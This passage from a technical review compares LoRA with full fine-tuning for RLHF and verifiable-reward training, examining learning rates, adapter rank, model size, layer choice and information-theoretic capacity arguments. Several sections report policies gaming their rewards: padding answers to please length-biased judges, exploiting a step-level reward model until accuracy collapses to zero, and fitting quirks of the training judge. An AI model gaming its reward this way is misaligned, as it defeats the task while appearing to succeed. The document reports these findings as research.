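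The nearest thing to a matched test is a short comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, October 2026), a study of how the choice of judge model affects training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, and a judge model's rating of the answer against that rubric served as the reward. The experiment falls outside RLHF as usually defined because it did not use a reward model fitted to human comparisons. But it shares an important feature with RLHF, since the reward is a fallible opinion about an open-ended answer.

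The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without PPO's value model. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, eight in this case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's:

A_i = ( r_i − r̄ ) / s

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the eight answers' rewards. If the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.8 gets A = 2 and becomes more probable, while one with a reward of 0.5 gets A = −1 and becomes less probable.

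The LoRA and full versions started from the same model and had the same training budget. The LoRA version used rank 32 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Liu and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. Before this training, the model scored 0.266.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA's gain as a share of the full gain |
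|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 together | 0.330 | 0.295 | 45% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, LoRA and full fine-tuning tied, so a study that used only this reward would have reported that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. With the two-judge reward, which left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, LoRA achieved less than half of full fine-tuning's improvement. The 95% confidence interval for LoRA's score ran from 0.276 to 0.314, below full fine-tuning's score of 0.330. LoRA reached the same score under all three rewards, while full fine-tuning scored higher as the reward improved.

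The learning rate is at least as good an explanation as limited adapter capacity, which Liu and colleagues think was the cause. They list one rate, 5e-6, for all runs. Google's reward models needed a rate ten times higher with LoRA than with full tuning, and He and colleagues found in more than 3,000 experiments on supervised tasks that LoRA is far more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings. A LoRA policy that had barely started to learn would also score about the same whichever reward was used. Limited capacity is possible, but these adapters were larger than those in the Google study, which matched full RLHF at rank 16 on the attention layers alone.

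Two other observations fit this explanation. In the run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the reward rose more slowly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The LoRA policy's answers also stayed about as long as the untrained model's, at 1,629 characters against 1,610, while full fine-tuning lengthened them to 3,869. Repeating the LoRA runs at 5e-5 would show whether rank or learning rate was limiting them. For now, the experiment shows what can happen when a team switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA without changing the learning rate.

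The tie is also harder to interpret because the answers differ in length. Judge models tend to favour long answers, and a policy can raise its reward by making answers longer without improving them. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 43% of answers reached the 4,000-character limit under full fine-tuning, compared with 1.4% under LoRA. Liu and colleagues therefore describe LoRA as a useful compromise that shortens answers with a small loss of score. However, full fine-tuning with a length penalty was a better compromise in their own results, as it scored 0.314, higher than LoRA, with answers that were nearly as short, at 1,815 characters.

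GPT-4o-mini also both trained and graded the policies in the tied comparison. On a larger set of questions, the fully tuned policy scored 33.9% when GPT-4o-mini graded it, but 30.8% when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different developer, graded the same answers. Some of what the policy learned was evidently specific to its judge. Liu and colleagues report no such regrading for the LoRA policies. Their scores may have fallen just as much under a different judge, or they may have fallen less, which would put LoRA ahead of full fine-tuning.

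The experiment supplies part of the control that Sun and colleagues lacked. None of the runs used a KL penalty, and the fully tuned policies still improved on their starting point. A short run of full training can evidently work without the penalty, which weakens the case that LoRA made it unnecessary on AlpacaFarm. The longer answers under full fine-tuning support their idea, since they suggest that LoRA kept the policy closer to where it began, though a low learning rate would have done so as well.

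The cost of a proper test has also fallen. In 2023 neither group could run full PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues have since fully trained a 4-billion-parameter model in an hour on eight H100 processors. RLHF on the Reddit or Anthropic data would need a reward model and usually a reference model, and a fair comparison would need several learning rates and repeated runs. Many university groups could still afford this.

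### Evidence from direct preference optimisation

Much of the recent work on preference data uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does away with both the reward model and reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of responses that people have already compared. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x) ) ] )

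This is the loss used to train a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. At the start, the policy equals the SFT model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-ratio of the preferred response to 3 and lowers that of the rejected one to −2, then with β at 0.1 the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (3 − (−2)) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

DPO results are weaker evidence about RLHF because the policy trains on a fixed set of responses rather than its own outputs. It therefore gets no feedback on its own mistakes, and there is no separate reward model to exploit. In this respect DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning, where LoRA had already performed well. LoRA could match full training under DPO and still fall behind in reinforcement learning. A failure under DPO would be more informative, since it would suggest that small adapters cannot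 easily represent the preferences at all.

The limited search found no direct comparison of LoRA with full training under DPO either. LoRA is common in this work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applied it at rank 8 to Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summary comparisons. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), a study of how to select preference data, every method used LoRA at rank 16. Such an experiment can rank ways of choosing data, but it can't show whether LoRA made all of them perform worse.

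*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) is the most extensive of these studies, with over 300 experiments on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Mistral models. The researchers trained the models on helpfulness and harmlessness data with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, using both LoRA and QLoRA, which adds quantisation, throughout. They noted that several of their findings differed from earlier results with full training.

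One of these studies tested what the Google study left out, a single policy that has to be both helpful and harmless. The researchers used DPO to train Mistral-7b-Instruct on one kind of preference or on both. A separate model then scored its responses to 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, giving higher scores to less toxic responses. The score rose from 1.27 to 3.52 after training on harmlessness alone, and to 2.17 after training on helpfulness alone. After training on both, it was −0.03, lower than before the DPO training. The researchers suggest this happened because similar prompts came with conflicting preferred responses.

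A small adapter might be especially bad at reconciling helpfulness with harmlessness, because it has fewer independent directions in which to change each layer. But fully trained models also face this trade-off, as the researchers note, and the earlier full-training results came from other models and tests. The starting model was not always suitable either. Mistral-7b, which had no instruction tuning, dropped from 1.26 to −3.70 after DPO on harmlessness alone, perhaps because DPO needs a model that can already follow instructions. Full DPO runs on the same two Mistral models, with the same data mixture, would show how much of the damage comes from LoRA.

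## The argument that reinforcement learning needs few trainable parameters

Matched experiments on human preference data are scarce, but there is a theoretical reason to expect LoRA to match full RLHF. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman, first author of the original PPO paper, and his colleagues argue that a model learns so little from each response in reinforcement learning that even a rank-1 adapter can store it all.

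The experiments in this work rewarded a model by automatically comparing its answers with known solutions, and involved no human preferences. Li and colleagues' review nevertheless cites the work, next to the AlpacaFarm experiment, as evidence about aligning models with human preferences. Whether the argument holds for RLHF depends on what changes when the score comes from a learned reward model.

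### One score per response

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the example carries some information, because the model can't predict it with certainty. Thinking Machines Lab puts this at about one bit per token for typical data, so a 40-token summary of the gymnastics post would carry about 40 bits. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the 40 tokens itself and receives only a score for them. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the response is.

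The argument can be made exact for the REINFORCE update given earlier. Call that update G. It is the gradient ∇ log π_θ(y|x) multiplied by the advantage A, the score minus the reference level. The gradient doesn't depend on the reward, so whatever G reveals about the reward has to come through A:

I(G; F | history) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B

F is the reward function, which the policy is not given in advance. The left-hand side measures how much information about F the update adds to what earlier training revealed. H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. If it can take two values, the update can add at most one bit, whatever the size of the model.

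Training often yields less than the limit. If a policy solves half of its problems, each result provides a full bit of information. If it solves one in a hundred, the average is about 0.08 bits, and if it solves none, it learns nothing.

A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, illustrates the difference with a model that must memorise a random number between 1 and N. A supervised learner is shown the number and needs very few examples. A learner that is told only "right" or "wrong" needs more attempts as N grows, and 60 small training runs followed this pattern. These runs are evidence about how fast reinforcement learning takes in information, but the claim about adapters also requires an estimate of how much information an adapter can hold.

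### The room in a rank-1 adapter

Thinking Machines Lab cites research which found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter. In one of the company's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of that model has about 3 million parameters, which at two bits each could store about 6 million bits. The company makes the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million responses, and predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results.

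The Reddit comparisons give an example closer to RLHF. Take a model with 32 layers and a width of 4096, and put rank-1 adapters on the four attention matrices of each layer:

- Each adapter has 4096 numbers in A and 4096 in B, which makes 8,192.
- Four adapters in each of 32 layers have 4 × 32 × 8,192 = 1,048,576 parameters.
- A labeller's choice between two summaries carries at most one bit, so 92,000 comparisons carry at most 92,000 bits.

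The smallest possible LoRA adapter on these matrices has 11 parameters for every bit in the labels. At two bits per parameter, it could hold about 2.1 million bits. Supervised training could fill it, since 92,000 human summaries of forty tokens each would carry about 3.7 million bits. A model needs less than that to learn from the summaries, because much of that information is accidental wording.

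*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervised training needs larger adapters because its examples contain accidental detail. Supervised training doesn't separate the features of an example that matter from those that don't, so the model has to store them all. In reinforcement learning, the features that matter correlate with high rewards across many responses, and the rest average out.

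### Experiments with checked answers

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH, with a reward for correct answers. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full training, within the noise of reinforcement learning. The company chose a Llama model because the Qwen models were pretrained on data that improved their maths, which makes it harder to measure what reinforcement learning adds.

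It then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset. Full training and LoRA at several ranks had almost identical learning curves and did similarly well on held-out problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With both methods, the model's reasoning grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking. Each method ran at its own best learning rate, so this is a fairer test than most of the comparisons on open models described earlier.

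Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of the company's training library, reports a successful reproduction on SmolLM3-3B. A rank-1 adapter matched full training in average training reward over 500 steps. The guide doesn't report either model's accuracy on held-out problems, so this is weaker support than the original experiments.

Morris and colleagues tested how far the adapter could shrink. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

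W + U Σ ( v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which picks out the directions along which the matrix acts most strongly. These matrices and the random matrices P₁ to P_u stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many layers can share. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%.

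Those 13 numbers take up 208 bits. The training run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four answers each, so its rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits. The useful part of what the model learned was evidently far smaller than that limit.

On harder problems, the number of trained parameters mattered more for one model than for the other. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

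| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

With about 100,000 trained parameters, the instruction-tuned model achieved 96% of the gain from full training, but the mathematics model achieved only 80%. Morris and colleagues followed other researchers' settings and used their scores for full training, so small gaps may reflect differences between the two sets of runs. They also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, and suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

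### Why enough room may not be enough

The bit count doesn't show that a low-rank matrix can express the change the model needs. Multiplying every entry of a weight matrix W by 1.1 takes one number to describe, but the change is 0.1W, which has rank 4096 for a typical 4096 by 4096 matrix, so no rank-16 adapter can make it. Similarly, someone with the starting model, the code, the random seeds and a list of 320,000 rewards could reproduce every weight of a fully trained model. The list is short, but the weight change it produces might still have a high rank.

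Nor does the count show that training will find a good adapter where one exists. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared full training with more than 12 parameter-efficient methods on mathematics problems. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training with automatically checked ones.) The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These are some of the results, with adapters at rank 32:

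| Method | Average reported in the paper | Plain mean of the six benchmark accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full training | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

LoRA fell short of full training on both averages and gained nothing on the plain mean. Too few trainable parameters can't be the reason, because DoRA, which trains the magnitude of the weights separately from their direction, has only slightly more parameters than LoRA and beat full training. PiSSA has exactly as many parameters as LoRA and differs only in initialising A and B from the strongest components of W, yet it destroyed the model's ability to solve problems.

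Yin and colleagues attribute PiSSA's collapse to a conflict with reinforcement learning, which tends to leave those strongest components alone. That explanation fits poorly with TinyLoRA, which also works along W's strongest directions and trained well. The main comparison used one learning rate for all methods, which may have suited some badly. Yin and colleagues also report that rank-1 adapters severely limit reasoning, the opposite of what Thinking Machines Lab found. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) takes a middle position, saying that LoRA matches full training in certain cases and that researchers understand it less well with checked rewards than in supervised training.

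A method from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) separates the size of the solution from the difficulty of finding it. Its researchers wanted trained models whose changes would fit into a few kilobytes, less than one five-hundredth the size of a rank-1 adapter on a 4-billion-parameter model. Training so few parameters directly often gave poor results, which they attributed to the sparse reward. They therefore used a model with more trainable parameters for exploration, then trained a compressible model to copy it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same approach, with TinyLoRA as the compressed form.

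Small adapters may also learn more slowly. *RL Learning with LoRA*, an account by the developer kalomaze of tests with the prime-rl library, reports that full training came out slightly ahead of LoRA at teaching a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort names. On the next task, putting shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 were well behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 steps. The gaps were wider on mathematics. Rewards were still rising on the sentence task, and kalomaze suspects that low ranks would catch up with more training. The runs also scaled adapters by α/√r instead of the usual α/r, which multiplies the contribution of a rank-64 adapter by eight and leaves that of a rank-1 adapter unchanged. The higher ranks may have learned faster for that reason alone.

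Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for 24 hours per run on one processor. Rank-8 adapters consistently did badly. Rank 256 helped some models, the best of which went from 28.9% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME problems, but it damaged two that had already been trained extensively in mathematics or reasoning. Khan and colleagues could not fit full training into the processor's memory, so their results only compare ranks with each other. A rank-8 adapter on such a model has millions of parameters, far more than the number of responses the processor could generate in a day. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain the poor results at rank 8, though the adapter may have learned too slowly for the time allowed.

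The adapters in the medical experiment by Liu, Harrington and colleagues had about 66 million parameters, so limited storage capacity is also very unlikely to explain LoRA's shortfall there.

### Whether the count carries over to RLHF

A reward model outputs a real number, which can carry more than one bit. If the advantage is stored as a 16-bit number, the limit rises from one bit per response to 16. Sun and colleagues trained their LoRA policy on 25,600 responses, so the scores could have carried at most 409,600 bits, while the adapter had 16.7 million parameters. The useful information would have been well below 409,600 bits, because changing a score from 1.203 to 1.204 has almost no effect on what the policy learns.

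The human labels set another limit. Someone who had the reward model's starting weights, training code, random seeds and 92,000 pairs of summaries could rebuild it exactly from the 92,000 one-bit labels. Its scores therefore can't reveal more than 92,000 bits about which summaries the labellers preferred, no matter how many responses it scores or how finely. The scores also reflect what the reward model learned in pretraining, which this count leaves out. The policy usually starts from a similar model, so it already has much of that knowledge, though it may still need to change its weights to act on it.

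The KL penalty adds no new information about human preferences, even though it supplies a number for every token. Each number is log( π_θ / π_SFT ) for a token the policy has just written, and both models are fixed before the reward arrives. The penalty doesn't take up room in the adapter either, because the frozen weights already contain the SFT model, so an adapter whose product BA is zero makes the penalty zero. PPO's value model also adds no new information, because its estimates come from earlier rewards.

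So neither the learned score nor the KL penalty makes a rank-1 adapter too small to store what a policy learns from RLHF. The larger difference is that a policy trained on a learned reward can also raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, as it did in the garbled gymnastics summary, whereas with checked answers it can reliably do so only by being right more often. A policy trained with a small adapter may exploit different mistakes from a fully trained one, or fewer of them, and we can't predict which from the bit count.

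The success of small adapters may also depend on what the model could already do. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that if rewards carry as little information as these estimates suggest, reinforcement learning should do little more than bring out existing behaviour, yet it works well. One possible explanation is that bringing out existing behaviour is enough to improve a model substantially. *Tina* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, proposes that LoRA mostly teaches a model the form of good reasoning. RLHF for summaries might be similar, since an SFT model already writes some good summaries and has to learn to write them more often. A preference that the SFT model almost never satisfies would be a harder test for LoRA.

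### Denser rewards and higher ranks

If information determines the rank a model needs, then a reward that carries more information per response should require a higher rank. Gernitis tested this prediction in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density* (2026), a student project for a Stanford course, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and MATH problems. One version of the reward checked the final answer. Another used a learned reward model to score each line of the reasoning. The densest rewarded every token according to how much more probability a larger model assigned it than the policy did. Gernitis tried five ranks and full training, with three runs of each.

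| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 256 | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 46.7% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Each reasoning step (best point in the run) | 46.7% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 40.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

The untrained model solved about 37.5% of the test problems. Rank 1 came close to full training under all three rewards, and higher ranks brought no consistent gain. The test set had only 100 problems, so each score is uncertain by about five points. Rank 4 trailed full training by more than that with the final-answer reward, but its three runs varied widely and the ranks on either side of it did better. Rank 1 kept up even though every run had a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

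Gernitis's runs were too short to test the information argument properly, though Gernitis concludes that it is false. Each run had 1,600 responses of at most 1,536 tokens. Even with one bit of reward per token, that is at most 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.1 million parameters and could hold roughly 2.2 million bits, so even the densest reward would barely have filled it, and a fair test would need many times more responses.

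The step-by-step reward is the closest of the three to RLHF, because a learned model supplied it. After 20 to 40 training steps, the policy began to exploit this reward by writing more and more reasoning steps, until it stopped giving answers and its accuracy fell to zero. This happened at every rank and under full training. Sidahmed and colleagues and Sun and colleagues had suggested that LoRA might keep a policy from exploiting its reward, but in this experiment even a rank-1 adapter with a KL penalty did not prevent it.

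*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also used a reward for every token. The policy, Qwen3-8B, reviews its own attempt at a problem and writes short notes on what went wrong. The same model with those notes in its prompt then acts as the teacher, and each token's reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's. With LoRA at rank 128, the policy solved 71.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 73.3% under full training.

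LoRA reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy, but the model had already scored 45.0% before this stage, so LoRA achieved 94% of full training's improvement. The gap of 1.6 points is about half a problem, as the test has only 30. Still, the order was the same on a larger set of 500 problems and on a model with 32 billion parameters: full training first, rank 128 second and rank 64 third.

Under the information argument, we would expect this order if the denser reward had begun to exceed the adapters' capacity. That is unlikely, because the rank-64 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter model had 52 million parameters. Liu, Shi and colleagues suspect that dense rewards suit LoRA because they give the adapter more guidance per response. Their comparison can't settle the matter because it tests LoRA only with the dense reward. Training LoRA and full versions from the same starting point with a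 single reward per response would show whether the gap depends on reward density.

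## Conditions under which LoRA falls short

LoRA can produce a worse policy than full RLHF even when the adapter has enough capacity for everything the model learns in RLHF. Thinking Machines Lab claims only that LoRA matches full training when a few details are right, chiefly the learning rate, the choice of layers, the batch size and the amount of data. Google's results suggest that model size and rank may also matter. The remedy depends on which condition isn't met. A team can correct a poor learning rate with a few more runs, but it needs full RLHF if its model is too small for LoRA.

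### Model size

Sidahmed and colleagues trained PaLM 2 policies of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. The win rates below come from the revised version of their paper, and the rewards come from the March version.

| PaLM 2 size | Win rate, full RLHF | Win rate, LoRA | Highest reward, full RLHF | Highest reward, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS (smallest) | 48.4% | 31.7% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| XS | 77.7% | 79.5% | 2.22 | 2.08 |
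| S (largest) | 87% | 86.5% | 2.27 | 2.18 |

At the smallest size, LoRA trails by 16.7 points. The group calls this gap marginal, which is hard to accept because it is wider than the 13 points that full RLHF gained over the SFT model on helpfulness. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the judge had rated only 200 summaries from each policy, luck in the choice of posts would produce a ten-point gap less than one time in twenty. LoRA's reward deficit also shrinks as size increases, from 0.28 at the smallest size to 0.14 and then 0.09.

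The meaning of the smallest policies' win rates depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an SFT model of the same size, full RLHF's 48.4% would mean that it failed to improve the summaries, and LoRA's lower rate would mean that it made them worse. The comparison would then be weak evidence about LoRA, because neither method worked. If the baseline is the SFT model of a larger PaLM 2, nearly matching it would be a good result for full RLHF, and LoRA's shortfall would be a real loss.

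LoRA may fall short on small models because a small pretrained model starts further from writing good summaries and so needs a larger change, which a low-rank matrix may not be able to express. A shortage of trainable parameters seems less likely, because although a smaller model gets a smaller adapter at a fixed rank, the adapter makes up a larger share of the model. The learning rate could also be responsible. Small models usually train best at higher rates, so if the group used one rate for every size, the smallest LoRA policy was probably the furthest below its best performance.

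The group's reward model results partly support the idea that LoRA improves relative to full tuning as models get larger. On the Reddit comparisons, LoRA's pairwise accuracy was 2.2 points below full tuning at the smallest size, 1.3 below at the middle size and 1.0 above at the largest. On the harmlessness data, LoRA went from 0.9 points behind to 2.5 ahead. But the trend was reversed on the task of judging an Android agent's actions, where LoRA was 3.1 points ahead at the smallest size and 0.9 behind at the largest.

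The chat-message policies in the March version are another exception. They all used the smallest PaLM 2, which did badly with LoRA on Reddit posts. On chats, however, LoRA beat full RLHF on both independent measures, summary quality and support from the source, at every rank tested from 8 to 64.

Later work on open models gives little reason to think that small size alone makes LoRA fail. When Thinking Machines Lab ran supervised training on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, high-rank LoRA did better than full training on one dataset and worse on another. In Gernitis's experiments with checked answers, rank-1 LoRA came close to full training on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A limited search up to October 2026 found no repeat of Google's size comparison on human preference data. Teams with small models have the least need for LoRA, because full RLHF takes far less memory at that size.

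### Rank

Google's results by rank, all for PaLM 2 S policies, are harder to interpret than those by size.

| Policy | Helpfulness win rate (SHP) | Highest reward on Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 57.9% | 2.09 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 60.1% | 2.05 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 58.3% | 2.14 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 61.3% | 2.18 |
| Full RLHF | 63.0% | 2.27 |

The revised paper states that quality rises with LoRA rank, but one of its table captions reports no significant variation. The March version describes a "monotonic increase" in reward with rank, although rank 4 scored below rank 1.

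Helpfulness dips at rank 8 and the Reddit reward dips at rank 4, which looks more like noise than an effect of rank. Rank 16 scores highest in both columns, but that would happen one time in sixteen if rank made no difference. If rank does have an effect, it is large enough to matter for helpfulness, where rank 1 achieved 61% of full RLHF's gain over the SFT model and rank 16 achieved 87%.

The reward models showed the opposite pattern. Rank 16 had the lowest pairwise accuracy of the four ranks on all three text datasets: 77.0% on Reddit summaries, 75.0% on harmlessness and 81.3% on SHP. The best ranks were 4, 8 and 1 respectively. This is possibly because the Reddit and harmlessness reward models were trained on the same comparisons many times, and a larger adapter can memorise more of them. A policy generates new responses at every step, so it has less opportunity to memorise.

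Higher ranks did not help on chat messages either. The LoRA policies had quality scores of 0.411 at rank 8, 0.390 at rank 16, 0.384 at rank 32 and 0.398 at rank 64. Sidahmed and colleagues don't report policies above rank 16 on the other tasks, so a higher rank might have closed the gap on helpfulness.

Short training runs are a poor test of rank. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's learning curves at different ranks were so similar at the start of supervised training that its researchers suspected a bug. The explanation lies in the factor 1/r. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each of rank 1:

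(α/r) BA = (α/r) ( b₁a₁ + … + b_r a_r )

Here b_i is a column of B and a_i is a row of A. Every column-row pair starts from the same random distribution, so the expected first update is the same for each. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so adding more pairs does not make the expected update larger. Training at different ranks diverges only later, as the pairs learn different things or a small adapter runs out of capacity.

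Comparing ranks can also understate the benefit of a high rank. He et al. cite studies that recommend setting α to twice the rank, because with a constant α the adapter may settle on a low-rank solution even when r is large. Thinking Machines Lab, however, kept α at 32 throughout and could not improve on that value, which is twice the rank only when r is 16.

### Learning rate

LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training because the adapter passes on only part of each gradient. Let G_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix W at step i, and η the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, full training changes W after t steps by

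ΔW = −η ( G₀ + … + G_{t−1} )

He and colleagues derive the corresponding change under LoRA for the early part of training, when A has hardly moved from its initial values. With the scaling factor α/r included, it is approximately

ΔW ≈ −η (α/r)² ( G₀ + … + G_{t−1} ) AᵀA

The product AᵀA compresses each row of the gradient to r numbers and expands it again, so He and colleagues describe the adapter as a gradient compressor. Take the earlier matrix of 4096 by 4096 with a rank of 16, and set α to 32:

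- The 16 directions in A capture a part of the gradient that is typically √(16/4096) = 1/16 as long as the whole.
- In a common set-up, A's initial entries lie between −1/64 and 1/64, and multiplying by them twice shrinks the result to about a third.
- The factor (α/r)² is 4.

Together these give 4/48, so at the same learning rate the LoRA update is about one-twelfth as long as the full one. Raising the rate about tenfold roughly makes up the difference.

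This arithmetic shows why the rate should be higher, but it doesn't explain the rule of ten, so the rule is based on experiments. The arithmetic leaves out the way Adam rescales gradients, and it implies that the factor should double when the matrix is four times as wide. In practice, the factor hardly depends on width, which *LoRA Training Dynamics*, a personal blog post, calls "very mysterious".

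Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, both in supervised training and in reinforcement learning with checked answers. The best LoRA rate changed by a factor of less than two between rank 4 and rank 512. The company has a commercial interest in LoRA doing well, because it sells a training service, Tinker, that uses it. But mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent reproduction on Qwen3-4B, also found that the best rate was around ten times higher for LoRA, and that LoRA matched full training on small datasets.

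The gap between the best learning rates for LoRA and full tuning varied more across Google's reward models. The best LoRA rate was ten times the best full-tuning rate on Reddit summaries and twenty times on harmlessness. On SHP, it was 2.5 times as high at ranks 1 and 4 and no higher at ranks 8 and 16. The SHP ratios may be too low, because full tuning did best at 2e-5, the lowest rate in the search, and an even lower rate might have worked better.

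According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, people often keep the learning rate from full training when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. The medical experiment by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, which lists one learning rate for both methods, may be an example. The constant α can cause the same problem. Sun and colleagues lost about six points by using the default value. Under Adam, lowering α has exactly the same effect as lowering the learning rate for B, so the two settings should be chosen together.

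It is less certain how much a poor learning rate harms performance. He et al. found LoRA highly sensitive to the learning rate in supervised training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA did well over a wider range of learning rates than full training. If that also holds for RLHF, a rate that is too low by a factor of three might do little harm. Nobody appears to have published comparable curves of performance against learning rate for policies trained on human preferences.

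The learning rate also affects comparisons between LoRA and its variants. When He and colleagues tuned the settings for each method, ordinary LoRA matched or beat most variants on supervised language and image tasks. Tuning each method separately might therefore have narrowed DoRA's lead over LoRA in the comparison by Yin and colleagues.

### The missing rate in the Google study

Sidahmed and colleagues list a single policy learning rate for Reddit posts, 1e-5, with no separate value for LoRA. They don't say whether they chose it in trials with full policies, LoRA policies or both.

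If both methods used a learning rate chosen in trials with full policies, LoRA probably trained at about a tenth of its best rate. It would then have tied with full RLHF on the largest model despite that low rate, and its poor result on the smallest model might be due more to the learning rate than to the model's size. If the trials used LoRA policies instead, full RLHF may have trained at ten times its best rate, which would have made LoRA look better than it is.

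LoRA seems more likely to have been handicapped, because 1e-5 was also the best learning rate for fully tuned reward models on the same data. But the handicap can't have been severe in every run, because Sidahmed and colleagues say that LoRA and full policies converged in a similar number of steps, and a policy trained at a tenth of its best learning rate should need noticeably more.

The chat-message results offer a rough check. The revised version lists a learning rate of 1e-4 for that task, ten times the Reddit rate, and LoRA beat full RLHF by 2.3 points, its largest lead on any text task. The rule of ten predicts this if both policies shared a rate. However, the March version lists 1e-5 for chat messages, and LoRA also did better there, though on a smaller model and different measures. Training both kinds of policy at 1e-5 and 1e-4 on the Reddit data would answer the question with four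 runs.

### Adapted layers

The Google group and Sun and colleagues both attached adapters only to the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done. Thinking Machines Lab found that in supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters did worse than feed-forward adapters of similar size (about 250 million parameters at rank 256, compared with about 240 million at rank 128). Adding attention adapters to a model that already had feed-forward ones brought no further gain.

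LoRA applied only to the attention layers likely falls short because full training changes the whole model, and most of the weights are in the feed-forward layers. An adapter on the attention layers cannot change those weights directly, however high its rank. It can only change the inputs to the frozen layers, which may not have a similar effect.

The company saw the same deficit with a mixture-of-experts model, with a smaller reasoning dataset, and in reinforcement learning on the MATH problems. One earlier paper it cites also found no gain from adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones, but another found that using both worked best. The MATH result is the most relevant to RLHF, because there too the policy learned from its own answers. No one seems to have tested which layers to adapt when the reward model is fitted to human preferences.

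If the deficit does carry over, the published comparisons with full RLHF understate how well LoRA can perform. Google's policies matched full RLHF on most tasks with adapters on attention alone, which may be the worse placement, and adapters on every layer might have closed the remaining gap on helpfulness. Adapting all the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B takes roughly 2.8 times as many parameters as adapting attention alone, but at rank 16 that is still only about 0.5% of the model.

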